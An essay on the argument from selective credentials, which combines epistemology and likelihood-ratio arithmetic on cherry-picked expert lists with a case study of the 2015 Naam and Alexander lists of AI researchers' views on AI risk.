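# Selective credentials: answering an accomplished skeptic with a list of accomplished people who disagree

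## The argument and the claims it can answer

Someone who argues from selective credentials answers one accomplished person's opinion by naming other accomplished people who hold the opposite one. Credentials here are any signs of competence that an outsider can see, such as degrees, posts, prizes, citations and products built. People use this argument wherever a technical question has public consequences, and have used it about smoking, evolution, climate change, economic policy, Covid-19 and the risks of artificial intelligence, often on both sides of the same debate.

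In a typical exchange, Ruth and Dan disagree about whether future AI systems could escape human control and do enormous damage. Before either has discussed how AI systems work, Ruth mentions that a famous programmer whose software runs much of the internet thinks the worry is silly. Dan replies by naming five equally famous programmers who are frightened that it could happen.

Written out, Ruth's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

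1. This programmer is outstanding at building software.
2. People who are outstanding at building software are good judges of what software can do.
3. He thinks the danger is imaginary.
4. So the danger is imaginary.

Dan's reply copies the form:

1. These five programmers are as outstanding as Ruth's.
2. People who are outstanding at building software are good judges of what software can do.
3. All five think the danger is real.
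4. So the danger is real, or at least Ruth's programmer does not settle the matter.

Dan seldom says which of those two conclusions he means, and his list supports them very unequally.

The premise that both arguments share cannot be a rule without exceptions, because it would then prove the danger both real and imaginary. It has to be a rule of thumb. That is how Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, treats argument from expert opinion in general: the conclusion stands for the time being and can fall when new information comes in. He supplies six questions for testing it. How credible is the expert? Does the claim lie within the expert's field? What exactly did the expert assert? Is the expert personally reliable? Do other experts agree? Does evidence back the assertion? Dan's list is the question about other experts with an answer attached. (He could as well have asked about the field.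 A person can write superb databases and know nothing special about machine learning.)

Walton also borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Pollock that fits Dan's case. A rebutter is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutter is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, which may still be true. In Pollock's example, you infer that an object is red because it looks red, then learn that a red light is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its appearance is no longer a reason to think so.

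Dan's list works better as an undercutter than as a rebuttal. To rebut Ruth, he has to rely on the premise they share, which the disagreement shows has failed for at least one celebrated programmer. To undercut her, he needs only the fact that equally celebrated programmers disagree, so being celebrated did not lead all of them to the right answer. But if the five on his list disagree with five thousand others, celebrated programmers may still be an excellent guide, and Dan has found the exceptions. How much he has undercut her argument depends on how many celebrated programmers are on each side, which neither of them has mentioned.

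### Three things Ruth may mean

Ruth may mean that no serious person believes in the danger. Dan can refute that by naming one person whom she would count as serious and who sincerely holds the view. More names help if the first turns out to be a bad example, but weak ones hurt, because Ruth will reply to the weakest. She could still say that anyone who believes in the danger is thereby not serious, but then no name could count against her, and she would no longer be saying anything about who believes what. Showing that the view is not confined to cranks is a modest but worthwhile result for Dan.

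Or she may mean that most qualified people reject it. This is a claim about the share of a reference class, meaning the fraction of all qualified people who hold the view in question. Dan's list is a selected list, because he chose the names for their opinion, and also a counter-list, because he offers it in reply to another expert. Suppose the reference class has 10,000 members. Five names then show that at least 0.05 percent of them fear the danger, and a hundred names would raise that minimum to 1 percent. Neither list sets an upper limit on the share, which could be 1 percent or 95 percent. Only a list with more than 5,000 names would contradict Ruth, which is far more than people produce in an argument, and anyone who compiled it would in effect have polled the field.

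We can learn just as little from Ruth's one programmer about what most of his colleagues think. Neither side has said which group they mean. Famous programmers, all programmers, AI researchers and people who study AI accidents are four different groups, and the share who hold a given view may differ in each. Someone who chooses the group after seeing the answers is being selective a second time.

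Finally, she may mean that the danger does not exist. Anyone's opinion supports that conclusion only if there is reason to think that the person would tend to believe in the danger if it were real and tend not to if it were not. Neither a list of names nor a perfect head count provides that reason, because neither shows how the people formed their opinions. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) writes in *Experts* that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not think a layperson justified in siding with the creationists.

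People shift between these claims in conversation. Ruth starts with "nobody serious", and Dan names someone. Ruth changes her claim to "hardly anybody", and Dan, who has just won a point with a name, answers with more names, though they don't show how common the view is.

### Why a layperson looks at credentials at all

Most people cannot judge the arguments on most technical questions, so advising both to stop trading names and look at the arguments helps only those who can. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, gives everyday examples, such as whether to get a vaccine booster or buy a beachfront house despite forecasts of rising seas, and says very few of us have the data and competence to answer even one of them ourselves. Grundmann, in a later chapter also called *Experts*, adds that how convincing a layperson finds an expert's claim does not correlate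 with whether it is true. Plenty of true theories sound absurd. Laypeople who cannot judge what to believe therefore fall back on judging whom to believe, which is how Thomas and Buckmaster (2013) describe the task in *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for Australian policy makers.

Credentials suit that task because they are easy to check. Huang observes in *Track Records* that it is easier to find out whether the scientific community recognises someone than how often that person has been right. In her computer model, even fully public track records can mislead.

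Credentials also carry real information. Goldman treats a degree or professional accreditation as a kind of testimony, in which established experts vouch that the holder has mastered the methods and knows the facts they regard as basic to the field. That testimony doesn't cover what the holder says twenty years later about a contested question.

Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that a virus causes AIDS. Thomas and Buckmaster use Martin Fleischmann, an example they take from the sociologists Harry Collins and Martin Weinel. Fleischmann was a Fellow of the Royal Society with an enviable scientific record, but he continued to believe in cold fusion, the supposed production of nuclear fusion near room temperature, against the scientific consensus. Collins and Weinel argue that a citizen could judge cold fusion correctly only by ignoring Fleischmann's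 credentials and asking what mainstream scientists had concluded. Both men are selected examples, so their cases prove that a distinguished scientist can go badly wrong in or near his own field, but not how often this happens.

### Goldman's problem and his five sources of evidence

Anyone listening to Ruth and Dan faces what Goldman calls the novice/two-expert problem, which is whether a layperson can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other, and on what grounds. Goldman's novice either has no opinions in the field or does not trust them enough to judge experts by them. Another expert could use their own knowledge of the field to test the two, but the novice cannot. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their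 eyesight is.

For experts, Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might do a similar job:

- (A) the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
- (B) agreement from other experts;
- (C) appraisals of the two by people competent to appraise them, which is where formal credentials belong;
- (D) signs of interest or bias;
- (E) the experts' track records.

He does not claim that the list is complete, and he thinks track records may be the best of the five when a novice can access them.

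A list of names draws on agreement among experts (B) and on their credentials (C). Credentials get people onto the list, but Dan picked people who match Ruth's programmer in fame, so (C) favours neither side. On agreement, Goldman's novice wants to know what proportion of all the relevant experts stands on each side, and Dan has given some of the names on one side without the total. Even the full proportion would count for less if the experts had taken their opinion from one another. The list uses none of the other three sources. If Dan had repeated the best argument that any of his five has made, Ruth could not have answered it by naming someone.

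Arguments help a novice less than it might seem. Goldman hopes that a novice who cannot follow the substance of a debate can still notice when one side keeps offering rebuttals that the other fails to answer, and infer that the first side has more expertise. Levy objects that a well-prepared debater will manage this whether he is a genuine expert or an industry shill, and Grundmann also gives the test almost no weight. The objection seems strongest against live debate, since a written exchange at least gives the novice time to check a quotation or a calculation.

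Levy's objection to (B) applies directly to counter-lists. People who reject mainstream climate science can also cite plenty of apparent experts who agree with them, so the novice has to decide whether those apparent experts are real ones, which is the problem he started with. Levy concludes that criteria like Goldman's only let us extend trust to new sources from ones we already rely on. This looks right for Ruth and Dan. If Ruth trusts her programmer and has never heard of three of Dan's five, somebody will have to vouch for those three.

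Grundmann tries to break the circle by having laypeople first treat membership of the scientific community as a minimal mark of expertise, unless they see signs that the community is working badly, and then look for agreement among its members. This is workable when one established discipline studies the question, as with the causes of climate change. It is harder to apply to questions about machines that nobody has built yet, where people also dispute which discipline should answer.

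### Appeals to authority and personal attacks

Ruth can complain that Dan's reply is an appeal to authority. It is, and so was her own argument, but that is not what is wrong with either. Logic textbooks long treated the appeal to authority as a fallacy. Walton holds that it is often reasonable, provided that the listener may question it, and that it becomes fallacious when the speaker treats the expert as beyond question or exploits the listener's reluctance to contradict an expert. Someone who accepts a doctor's diagnosis is appealing to authority fairly, because he did not choose the doctor for the diagnosis. If he sees six doctors and tells his family only about the one who said what he hoped to hear, the appeal is much worse, even though that doctor's credentials are just as good, because he selected the doctor for the diagnosis.

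A counter-list is also not a personal attack. Dan could have called Ruth's programmer arrogant or pointed out that he is rich. Instead, he relies on the programmer's high standing, since naming people "just as famous" only counts if the programmer's fame does.

Some facts about the person are nonetheless fair to raise. Walton says to ask whether an expert is biased, honest and conscientious, and Goldman's scheme lists interests as source (D). Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who looked at published studies of new cancer drugs and found that 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. If Ruth's programmer owns a large stake in an AI company, Dan may say so for the same reason, but that reason doesn't extend to the man's manners.

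### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is a standard measure of how far a piece of evidence should change someone's belief in a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose you work in an office without windows and wonder whether it is raining. A colleague walks in with a wet umbrella. If 60 in every 100 people who come in on rainy days carry a wet umbrella, and 2 in every 100 do on dry days, perhaps because of an earlier shower, the ratio is 60 divided by 2, or 30. You multiply your starting odds by this ratio. If you had put the odds of rain at 1 to 4 (a 20 percent chance), they become 30 to 4 (about 88 percent). Your colleague is also wearing shoes, but people wear shoes to the office in any weather, so that ratio is 1 and the shoes don't change the odds.

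Goldman applies the same measure to testimony. The evidence is now an expert's belief in a claim, and the ratio compares how likely she would be to believe it if it were true with how likely she would be if it were false. If she would believe it either way, the ratio is 1, whatever prizes she has won.

The ratio also depends on how the evidence reached you. Suppose your colleague wants to convince you that it is raining, and he takes a wet umbrella from a lobby stand that has one every day of the year. The umbrella is then no evidence of rain, because he could have brought you a wet one in any weather. Dan's five names are nearly as uninformative if he could have found five like them whether or not the danger is real.

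## How much a chosen name or list can show

Arguing from a list of names to the truth of a claim takes two steps. The first is to infer from the names what share of qualified people hold the view, and the second is to infer from that share whether the view is true. Selecting the names makes the first inference unreliable. Even if we knew the exact share, it would be limited evidence for the claim, so it helps to estimate roughly how strong that evidence is before turning to the names.

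Suppose that either half of all accomplished programmers doubt that AI is dangerous, or only one in twenty does. Suppose also that programmers are moderately good judges, so that the chance that half of them doubt it is 80 percent if the danger is imaginary and 40 percent if it is real. Learning for certain that half of them doubt it would have a likelihood ratio of 2 (80 divided by 40) in favour of the danger being imaginary. No list of names, however long, could give Ruth stronger evidence that the danger is imaginary, as long as the names are relevant only because they indicate what share of programmers doubt it.

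### Drawing a name and hunting for one

Suppose that some of 1,000 equally accomplished programmers are doubters, meaning they think the danger is imaginary. You want to know whether there are 50 doubters (5 percent) or 500 (50 percent), and at first you consider both equally likely.

The chance that a name drawn at random from a group belongs to a doubter is 50 percent if half the group doubts and 5 percent if one in twenty does. Drawing one doubter therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of the larger share. If the two shares seemed equally likely before the draw, the odds are now 10 to 1 for the larger one, a probability of about 91 percent. If you drew ten different names and all were doubters, the ratio would be more than ten billion.

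Ruth instead reads interviews and asks around until she finds a doubter. She is almost certain to succeed whether there are 50 doubters or 500, so the ratio is very close to 1. The same is true if she keeps going until she has ten. Her ten could even be the same people you pulled out of the hat.

You can use the figures above to work out what both results imply about the danger itself. The doubter drawn from the hat gives a ratio of about 1.8 in favour of the danger being imaginary, and the doubter Ruth searched for gives a ratio of about 1.

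Often you won't know how Ruth found her programmer. If you think it equally likely that she hunted for a doubter or that she asked one programmer at random and would have told you his answer whatever it was, the ratio is only about 1.4, well below the midpoint between 1 and 10. A doubter's name is much more likely to turn up if she hunted for one, so once you hear such a name, hunting becomes the more likely explanation. For the ratio to reach 5, you would have to start out about 94 percent sure that she hadn't hunted.

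### How famous the name is

Ruth can reply that her man is not just any one of a thousand, since he is among the most famous programmers alive. This does help her, because it means she had fewer people to search through. Suppose she would have been satisfied with any doubter among the *k* most famous. If *p* is the share of doubters, the chance that all *k* of them believe in the danger is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one is a doubter is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. (The formula assumes that fame has nothing to do with opinion and that the famous made up their minds separately.)

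| Number of people Ruth would have accepted (*k*) | Chance of a doubter among them if 50% doubt | Chance if 5% doubt | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 14.3% | 6.1 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40.1% | 2.5 |
| 30 | nearly 100% | 78.5% | 1.3 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 99.4% | 1.0 |

So a name from the very top can be some evidence. But *k*, the number of people Ruth would have been happy to name, is easy to underestimate. "One of the most famous programmers alive" might cover people who designed languages, wrote operating systems or founded companies. If she would also have accepted a well-known physicist or a billionaire, *k* is probably in the hundreds.

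The rank of the person Ruth names can matter too. Suppose she starts with the most famous programmer, works downwards, and names the first doubter she comes to. If she names the man in second place, you learn that he is a doubter and that the person above him is not. The ratio is then 5.3, and it falls by almost half with each further place. It is 1.5 in fourth place and below 1 in fifth, where the name becomes evidence that doubters are rare. A name from tenth place would favour the smaller share by about 32 to 1. Hardly anyone searches that methodically, but a listener who has never heard of Ruth's expert may reasonably wonder what better-known experts think.

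### Two lists, and a short list

Dan now names ten programmers who fear the danger. If everyone who isn't a doubter fears it, there are either 950 such people or 500, and he could have found ten in either case. His list therefore has a ratio of about 1, like Ruth's. You combine the lists by multiplying their ratios, which again gives about 1, so the twenty names together give you almost no reason to change your estimate. Adding more names on both sides doesn't change this until one side starts to run out of names.

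A list is informative when the person compiling it could have run out of names. Suppose Ruth writes to the 20 best-known programmers, gets an answer from each, and tells you about every doubter among them. She finds two. If half of all programmers doubt, the chance of exactly two doubters in 20 is about 1 in 5,500. If 5 percent doubt, it is about 19 percent. Her result therefore favours 5 percent over half by roughly 1,000 to 1, even though both people she names agree with her. The two names would have seemed more persuasive if she hadn't mentioned the other 18.

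Outsiders can sometimes tell how hard somebody has searched. Suppose a campaign has spent years and a lot of money asking 10,000 qualified people to sign a statement, and 200 have signed. Many people who agree with a statement don't sign it, but even if only one in five would, 200 signatures suggest that about 1,000 people agree, or 10 percent of those asked.

In the same way, a weak argument can count against the speaker who chose it. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, a note on the website Gwern.net, models arguments as random numbers scattered around an unknown average, which the listener tries to estimate. If she hears every argument, one that falls below her estimate should lower it. If she hears only those an opponent has selected, the same argument can rationally raise her estimate, because a weak argument from someone free to pick his best suggests that the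 ones he left out are no better.

### Filtered evidence

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses the general problem in his 2007 essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* He imagines a clever arguer hired to sell you a box that might contain a diamond. The arguer can't lie, but he can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. If there are enough kinds of sign to choose from, and you raise your estimate of the chance of a diamond each time he mentions a favourable one, he can make you believe whatever he likes.

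Yudkowsky's answer is that you should not update on the blue stamp alone. You should update on the fact that a speaker who follows a particular rule told you about the blue stamp. He illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to be biased two to one towards heads or two to one towards tails. He flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads? He says it could be almost anything, depending on why he reported those three flips, and it is easy to check that he is right:

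- If he decided before flipping to report the fourth, sixth and ninth flips whatever they were, you have three fair observations. Each doubles the odds, so the probability that the coin favours heads is 8/9, or 89 percent.
- If he reports any three heads whenever there are at least three, he would have had something to report 99.7 percent of the time with the one coin and 70 percent of the time with the other. The probability is 59 percent.
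- If he reports the first three heads, the other six of the first nine flips were tails, and the probability is 11 percent.
- If he reports all the heads, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6 percent.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with the Monty Hall problem. You choose one of three doors, hoping for the one with money behind it, and the host opens another door and shows you an empty room. You see the same empty room whatever rule the host follows, but whether you should switch depends on the rule. If he always opens an empty door that you didn't choose, you should switch to the remaining one. If he always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, the two closed doors are equally good. If he opens a door only when you have already picked the money, you should stay where you are.

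In a companion essay, *The Bottom Line*, he compares the clever arguer with a curious inquirer, whose conclusion depends on the boxes because he examines them before writing down how likely it is that one of them holds the diamond. The arguer's conclusion depends on which box's owner paid him more, so it is evidence only about the payment. Dan's list resembles the arguer's conclusion because Dan knew what it had to show before he had any names.

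One remedy is to listen to two clever arguers, one for each box. Yudkowsky says that most legal systems rest on this idea, since someone always has a motive to bring up each piece of evidence. He thinks it works almost as well as a single curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers. It works less well for Ruth and Dan, because they are exchanging names rather than arguments. In an argument, each side has a reason to supply what the other left out. But if Ruth and Dan each name ten programmers out of a thousand, they leave out 980, and neither has any reason to mention people who are undecided.

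Yudkowsky also warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument because someone selected it. If an argument annoys you, you probably know the subject and have already heard the best points on your own side. You then have no reason to suppose the speaker is hiding evidence that favours you, so the blue stamp still counts. The box might not have had a blue stamp, whereas some doubter was nearly certain to exist, which is why Ruth's counts for so little.

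### What silence shows

What a speaker leaves out can also be evidence. Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives an extreme example. A merchant sells a box that holds anything from 0 to 100 apples. He knows how many are in it, the buyers know that he knows, and he may be vague but may not lie. If he says "at least six", the buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The merchant foresees this, so he tells them the true number.

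Economists call this result unravelling because of what happens when there are many sellers. The seller with the best product discloses its quality to stand out from the rest. The seller with the second best then has a reason to do the same, and so on until only the seller with the worst stays silent.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and may hide some but not misreport any. If the buyer can tell that he is hiding something, she assumes the worst about it, so his best policy is to hide nothing that matters. Milgrom then considers a buyer who can take in only a few items. In one equilibrium (a set of strategies that nobody gains by departing from alone), the salesman shows her his best few, and she assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one he showed. It is sensible to treat the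 credentials on a list of five names the same way, and assume that a sixth person would probably have been no more impressive than the weakest of the five.

According to the unravelling argument, if Ruth knew of a survey in which most programmers doubted the danger, she would cite it, because a survey is stronger evidence than a name. She cites a name instead, so either she knows of no survey or she knows of one that went the other way. How much this weakens her case depends on how likely she is to have seen a survey. Suppose you start out thinking it equally likely that most programmers doubt the danger and that few do. If there was an 80 percent chance that she had seen a reliable survey, her not citing one should lower your probability that most of them doubt it from 50 percent to 17 percent. If the chance was only 20 percent, your probability should fall to 44 percent.

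The paper *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes the same weakness in the market for goods. A seller tests his product, and the test is occasionally inconclusive. He announces good results and says nothing about bad ones. The buyer can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one, so he slightly overrates a bad product.

Unravelling fails in other ways too. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind the basic result and note that several are often strong. At least four fail in arguments about names. The speaker must know the whole truth, but Ruth has never counted the programmers. Disclosure must take no money or effort, but a proper survey takes months. When disclosure does take money or effort, only sellers above a certain quality disclose, which fits Dranove and Jin's casual observation that highly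 ranked hospitals advertise their rankings while average ones don't. The audience must draw the right conclusion from silence, but many participants in an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, were not suspicious enough. The audience must also know what range of quality to expect. Someone who has no idea whether the world contains 500 accomplished programmers or 500,000 can't tell whether a hundred names is a lot.

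A speaker may also avoid learning how opinion is divided. Dranove and Jin describe models in which a duty to disclose makes sellers gather less information. Their example is a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish them. Someone whose list of names is persuading people has a similar reason not to commission a poll.

Selection can mislead even when every expert involved is honest and unbiased. Dranove and Jin cite work by Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp on credit ratings, in which each agency's estimate is right on average, but the published ratings are too favourable because the issuer of a bond shops around and discloses selectively. Similarly, suppose six honest surveyors value your house, and their errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of £10,000. If you show a buyer only the highest valuation, it will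 be about £12,700 too high on average.

### Answering like with like

If Dan answers a name with a name, he has to choose which one. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) gave students at Tel Aviv University a similar choice. They asked the students to imagine arguing in a public debate that education had improved in most of the world's capitals, just after an opponent had produced indisputable evidence that it had got worse in Bangkok. The students had equally good evidence of improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels, but time to present only one. Half of the 38 students picked Manila, and no other city got more than 21 percent. Another 62 students got the same question with Amsterdam in place of Bangkok, and 78 percent of them picked Brussels.

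It is odd that this matters, because the claim is about most capitals, and Manila and Cairo each count as only one. The students may have assumed that neighbouring cities have similar schools, so Glazer and Rubinstein tried a question where that explanation seems less plausible. Two people argue about which of two television channels is better, using an expert's reports on each weekday. One cites Tuesday's report, and the other can reply with Wednesday's or Thursday's, which both favour his channel. About 69 percent of 58 students thought Wednesday's was the better reply. The groups of students were small, and Glazer and Rubinstein say that more experiments are needed.

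Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that the preference need not be a mistake, and build a small model to show why. Each of five items of evidence favours one of two debaters, and the listener wants to side with whoever has at least three. The debaters know all five items. They can't lie, they never mention an item that favours the other side, and the listener has time to hear only two items in total. The five items can be split between the debaters in 32 ways, and Glazer and Rubinstein count how many of these leave the listener on the wrong side.

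If one debater speaks alone and wins by producing any two items in his favour, the listener decides wrongly in the 10 of 32 cases where exactly two items favour him. People usually apply this rule to a list of names. The listener can reduce her mistakes to four by requiring both items to come from the group 1, 2 and 3 or both from the group 4 and 5. A debater with three good items always has two in the same group, while a debater with only two often doesn't. The listener still hears only two items, but she makes fewer mistakes because the debater has less freedom to choose them.

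If both debaters speak at the same moment, with one item each, she makes at least five mistakes. If they speak in turn, she can get down to three, the minimum for any debate of these kinds, but only with a rule about which replies count. Under Glazer and Rubinstein's rule, only item 2 adequately answers item 1, and only item 4 adequately answers item 3. Items 1 and 3 therefore don't answer each other, so between those two, whoever speaks first wins. Every rule that limits her to three mistakes has some pair like this, although all five items carry equal weight.

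This happens because listeners also infer from a reply what the debater could not say. When someone answers Bangkok with Cairo, listeners take it as an admission that Manila does not support the debater's side. Glazer and Rubinstein find the same logic in an earlier model by Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty, where a speaker may show only one of several equally informative signals. Under the best rule, the signals have a fixed order, and a listener who is shown the fourth concludes that the first three were unfavourable. Ruth's programmer from fifth place ran into the same problem.

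So if Ruth names the creator of a famous operating system, Dan should look for someone who has done similar work. If he names a philosopher instead, the audience will suspect that he couldn't find a programmer. A close match is also better evidence because it is harder to find. Suppose we don't know whether 5 or 50 percent of such people fear the danger. If only three people fit the description, finding a worried one among them would be about 6 times as likely at 50 percent as at 5 percent, as in the table above. Finding a worried celebrity of any kind would be about equally likely in either case.

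The model only partly supports this advice. Glazer and Rubinstein also tested the simple rule that a debater must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the Far East. With their five cities, this rule produces seven mistakes, more than letting one debater speak alone under the grouping rule. The model also assumes that the debaters know all the evidence, whereas Dan may answer with a philosopher simply because he reads philosophy.

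### The objection that all testimony is selected

Ruth can object that if selection made testimony worthless, you could never learn anything from anyone, because somebody picked every witness you hear. Editors choose whom to interview, and teachers choose which books to assign.

But selection does no harm by itself. The programmer drawn from the hat was selected too, and her opinion had a ratio of 10. The harm depends on the rule the speaker used to find the name, and in particular on whether he would have given you the same name if that person had held the opposite view. The man who saw six doctors and told his family about only one would not have named that doctor if the doctor had said the opposite.

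Many rules fall in between, because they never mention opinions but still favour one side. An honest journalist might think it sensible to interview only programmers who have published something about AI risk, but people who worry about a danger are more likely to write about it. Suppose that 60 percent of those who worry have published something, compared with 6 percent of those who don't. If 5 percent of 1,000 programmers worry, 30 worriers and 57 others have published, so about a third of the people she might interview are worried. If half of all programmers worry, about nine in ten of those people are. A randomly picked interviewee is therefore about 2.6 times as likely to be worried in the second case as in the first. That is weaker evidence than a random pick from all programmers, where the ratio would be 10, but it is still useful.

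Ruth and Dan could repair their argument fairly easily by agreeing on a rule before either looks anything up. They might take the last ten winners of some programming prize, ask all ten, and count every answer. Suppose three of the ten are doubters. If the question is still whether 5 or 50 percent of programmers doubt the danger, this result favours 50 percent by about 11 to 1, even though Dan will probably feel that he has won by seven to three.

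## Programmers and AI researchers on AI risk, 2015 to 2017

By the spring of 2015, the best-known people warning about advanced AI were the software magnate Bill Gates, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Elon Musk, who ran a car company and a rocket company. None of them was an AI researcher, and journalists responded by quoting AI researchers who disagreed. *Popular Science* ran an article headlined "Bill Gates Fears AI, But AI Researchers Know Better". The website Fusion profiled Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, and pictured him facepalming whenever he heard Musk or Hawking on the subject.

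In May, the writer Ramez Naam turned this kind of reply into a list. In Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), he noted that none of the three had worked substantially with AI as far as he knew, and then quoted four people who had:

- Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said the popular fear confuses intelligence with autonomy, because a smart computer need not have goals of its own.
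- Michael Littman, a professor at Brown University, took some near-term dangers seriously, such as trading algorithms crashing the economy, but thought it unrealistic to expect computers to wake up and turn on us.
- Yann LeCun, Facebook's director of research, said that most people who ask whether an AI might remove its own safeguards are not AI researchers, or even computer scientists.
- Ng said that most of the people he talks to don't think we are on a path to machine consciousness.

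Only Etzioni gives much of a reason. LeCun comments on who the worriers are, so Naam was using LeCun's credentials to support a remark about other people's lack of credentials. Ng reports what his acquaintances think. Ng and Littman also reject a particular story, in which machines become conscious or wake up. Other researchers feared a capable system pursuing the wrong goals, and such a system might do as much damage without being conscious.

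Naam's list still matters if the only reason to worry was that Gates, Hawking and Musk were worried, because several people who knew far more about AI weren't. But his title is about what AI researchers think, and four of them are too few to show that. The list soon spread. Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*, announced it on the blog of Littman's own department, including his sentence about computers waking up but omitting the dangers he took seriously.

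### Alexander's counter-list

Scott Alexander replied to Naam the same month in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He had followed the subject since about 2007, when, he says, people told him to come back once somebody other than internet crackpots believed in the danger. After Gates, Hawking and Musk spoke up, people told him that those three weren't real experts. He complained that Naam and the press kept quoting the same few researchers, such as Ng and LeCun, and never mentioned that others disagreed. So he offered what he himself called "kind of a counter-list", with three criteria:

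1. The person is among the most prestigious researchers, either a full professor at a good university with many highly cited papers or a very well respected scientist at a big company.
2. The person works on AI and machine learning.
3. The person has said firmly, and more than once, that they take seriously "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI".

The singularity is a hypothetical point at which self-improving machines far surpass human intelligence. The first two criteria describe a reference class, and the third selects people from it by their opinion. People rarely state the rule behind a list of names so openly, and doing so lets us check the names against it.

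| Person | What Alexander quotes | Does it express fear of serious danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, co-author of the classic AI textbook | Capable systems whose values differ from ours could cause problems, perhaps species-ending ones | Yes |
| David McAllester, Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | Self-improving machines are inevitable and "incredibly dangerous", though the early stages will be safe | Yes |
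| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | Superintelligence would come close to absolute power, and careful preparation might avert disaster | Yes |
| Steve Omohundro, formerly of the University of Illinois | Advanced AI systems will probably share certain basic drives, which we must understand to get a good future | Yes |
| Murray Shanahan, Imperial College London | The singularity is both an existential threat and an existential opportunity | Yes |
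| Richard Sutton, University of Alberta | Superhuman machines won't be under our control, and we need institutions to make this turn out well | Partly |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber, University of Lugano | Russell's concerns "seem reasonable" | Mildly |
| Andrew Davison, Imperial College London | Superhuman AI may arrive within 20 to 30 years, and he is not among the super-optimists | Mildly |
| Marcus Hutter, Australian National University | Competing artificial agents may grow ever more intelligent, and the value of an individual life may suddenly drop | Unclear |
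| Hans Moravec, formerly of Carnegie Mellon University | Machines will surpass us by 2050 and are our evolutionary heirs | No, he welcomes it |
| Alan Turing, founder of computer science | We should expect machines to take control at some stage | It is only a forecast |
| I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague | A machine cleverer than any human would design still better ones, and would be the last invention we need to make | As quoted, only a forecast |

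By this count (other readers might move a name or two), five of the twelve clearly describe a serious danger, and three more do so partly or mildly. Moravec is included because the third criterion says "and/or". He expected the singularity and looked forward to it, so he belongs on a list of researchers who took superhuman AI seriously, but not on a list of those who feared it. Citing the post as "twelve experts who are afraid of AI" therefore misrepresents his view. Good belongs on the list more clearly than Alexander's quotation shows. The quotation stops just before Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, which is the best justification for including him.

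Some of the quotations aren't in the researchers' own words. Alexander quotes Amazon's descriptions of Moravec's and Shanahan's books, and Shanahan's book had not come out yet. McAllester's "incredibly dangerous" comes from a newspaper article, although Alexander also quotes McAllester's blog, which is more measured. Alexander also applies the first criterion a little loosely, since Omohundro and Moravec had both left their professorships and neither worked at a big company.

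The twelve had not all formed their opinions independently either. Legg took his doctorate at the Dalle Molle Institute, a Swiss AI laboratory. Hutter had worked there, and Schmidhuber was also affiliated with it. Russell describes a danger that he credits Omohundro with explaining, and Schmidhuber's comment is an endorsement of Russell. Turing and Good worked together at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. Davison says his view comes partly from a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. None of this makes any of them wrong. But good arguments and bad ones that sound good can both spread among researchers this way, so the twelve names are weaker evidence than twelve independent judgements would be.

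### Which of the three claims it answers

Alexander was replying to people who said that no real expert took the danger seriously. Russell alone is enough to refute that, so the post fully succeeds on this point even if a reader thinks Moravec or Davison is a poor example.

Like Dan's five names, the list sets only a minimum for how many researchers agreed. Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, makes the same point about collections of quotations in general. They can show that worry is no longer a fringe view, but it is hard to infer the distribution of opinion from them without knowing how many names there are in total and what filters decide which ones we hear about. To address this, Grace surveyed the field.

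Two people on the list describe their colleagues' views. McAllester writes that most computer science academics dismiss any talk of real success in AI. Russell says that senior people who had never shown concern in public were telling themselves privately that the problem was serious. These remarks are better evidence than the list about the share of researchers who were concerned, though they suggest different answers. They are still the impressions of two men, one of whom was trying to persuade his colleagues.

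The most useful parts of the post for judging whether the danger is real are the reasons that Russell and Omohundro give, which would be just as good if nobody had heard of either man. Alexander thought the serious disagreement was about whether AI might improve so suddenly that nobody would have time to prepare, and he saw less evidence than he would have liked that most AI researchers with opinions understood that possibility. If he was right, the opinions of researchers on both sides are weak evidence, because they would have been much the same whether or not the possibility was real (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

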